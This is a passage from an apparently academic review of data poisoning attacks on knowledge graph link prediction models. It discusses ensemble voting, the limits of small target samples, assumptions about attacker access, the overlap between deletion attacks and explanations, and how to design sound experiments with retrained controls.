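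One remedy is to combine several models by voting. Zhu and colleagues rescaled the scores that each of ten models gave for a query to between −1 and 1, then added them up. This cut the share of conflicting queries by 66% to 78%. Méroué and colleagues also found that voting helped every model, though much of the instability remained. Voting does not defend against poisoning, because all the models learn from the same edited facts. However, comparing the combined predictions of clean models with those of attacked models would make the effect of the edits easier to see.

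### Few targets and well-informed attackers

Many of the targeted experiments above used only 100 facts, about 0.5% of the FB15k-237 test set. If 60 of 100 random targets still rank first after an attack, the share among all similar facts could plausibly be between 50% and 70%. Comparing two attacks on the same targets removes part of this uncertainty, but not the noise from retraining. In the test by Lonardi and colleagues, the difference between 78% and 72% of targets still ranked first was only three facts.

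Full access to the model is also unrealistic, but attacks based on rules or a language model often did as much damage without it. Those attackers still had the complete training graph, which may be even less realistic. Anyone can download Wikidata, but an outsider wouldn't know which part of it a company trains on or what private facts the company adds. The experiments by Xi and colleagues are closer to this situation because their attackers had only 50% to 70% of the graph.

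### When an attack is also an explanation

The fact whose deletion damages a prediction most is also a natural explanation for it. Lonardi and colleagues formalise this as a "necessary explanation", the smallest set of training triples whose removal, followed by retraining, pushes the answer furthest down the ranking. A deletion attack solves the same problem, except that the set need not be small.

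Attacking a prediction and explaining it differ in how they treat the number of deleted facts. Suppose deleting one fact drops an answer from rank 1 to 16, and deleting two drops it to 31. An attacker allowed two deletions prefers the larger drop. Lonardi and colleagues argue that neither option is better as an explanation, because a longer explanation is harder to understand.

When several facts each support a prediction, as in Rossi's Obama example, the prediction has no short necessary explanation. But any one of those facts might be enough for the prediction on its own, which would make it a "sufficient explanation". In an example from Lonardi and colleagues, the prediction that Paris is in Europe follows from facts linking Paris to Île-de-France, Île-de-France to France, and France to Europe. These facts explain the prediction even if deleting them would not change it.

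Explaining a prediction clearly and damaging it are separate goals, so a readable explanation may be a weak attack. The rule-based method of Betz and colleagues gives reasons a person can follow, but when Lonardi and colleagues deleted the facts it chose, 43 of 50 targets still ranked first, slightly more than the 39 for the one-fact version of Kelpie.

Added facts are less suitable as explanations of a prediction. An absurd added fact can move a vector a long way, which shows how sensitive the model is but not why it made the original prediction. Lonardi and colleagues therefore propose "latent explanations", which are limited to missing facts that a generative model rates as likely.

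Retraining noise is a problem for both uses, because the deleted fact gets credit as an attack and as an explanation even if the answer would have lost first place without the deletion. Even a reliable explanation describes only the model. Lonardi and colleagues point out that if a recorded interaction between two drugs raises a treatment's score, this doesn't show that the interaction makes the treatment work.

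### What carries over to other models

The formulas for vector shifts transfer best to other models because they apply to any model that compares dot products. The gap between worst-case and random shifts also appears in image classifiers and recommender systems, although its size depends on the model.

Any poisoning experiment needs retrained controls if the model's training involves chance. Zhu and colleagues took the idea of predictive multiplicity from work on ordinary classifiers, and Méroué and colleagues cite a study in which changing the seed altered which words a language model treated as influential. Evasion attacks on finished image or text models don't need these controls because they involve no retraining.

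Results about particular edits generalize much less well. Whether symmetry attacks succeed depends on how a score function treats reversed triples. Deletions usually do more harm than additions, but there are exceptions among link prediction models, and the pattern may not hold for graphs with one kind of link or for tasks such as node classification. Edit budgets don't transfer to images, and the argument against evasion doesn't apply to models that read text or a graph when they answer.

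### Designing a sound test

A sound test of a poisoning attack needs at least three sets of retrained models: some trained on the unedited graph, some on the graph after random edits, and some on the graph after the chosen edits. The random edits should match the chosen ones in number, in type and in distance from the target, because deleting a fact next to the target does more harm than deleting one elsewhere. The result to report is then

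attack effect = average MRR after random edits − average MRR after chosen edits

The unedited runs show how much of the total drop comes from retraining. In Betz and colleagues' rerun on FB15k-237, retraining caused most of DistMult's drop.

Each set should include several seeds run on the same type of graphics card. Using 100 new targets for each seed would enlarge the sample without editing any one graph more heavily. Ten seeds would then cover 1,000 facts and narrow the uncertainty on a share near one half from about ±10 percentage points to ±3. The filter should stay the same throughout, and someone should check whether the new top answers are true.

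This would be feasible on the standard benchmarks. Testing five attacks and two controls at one budget, with ten seeds, six models and seven graphs, would take 2,940 runs, fewer than *Mind The Margins* used. Reporting every variant of an attack, not only the most damaging one, would take no extra compute.

Retraining changes all the vectors at once, so separating entity effects from relation effects takes an additional step. Rossi's Kelpie suggests a way to do it. Starting from the clean model, a researcher could freeze everything except the head's vector, train that vector on the edited facts, and record the new rank of the right answer. Repeating this with only the relation's vector free, and then only the answer's, would show which of the three accounts for the damage. Each run should be compared with an identical run on the unedited facts, since retraining even one vector adds some noise.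 The results could then be grouped by how many training facts each entity and relation has, to test directly whether rare relations are as fragile as the indirect evidence suggests.
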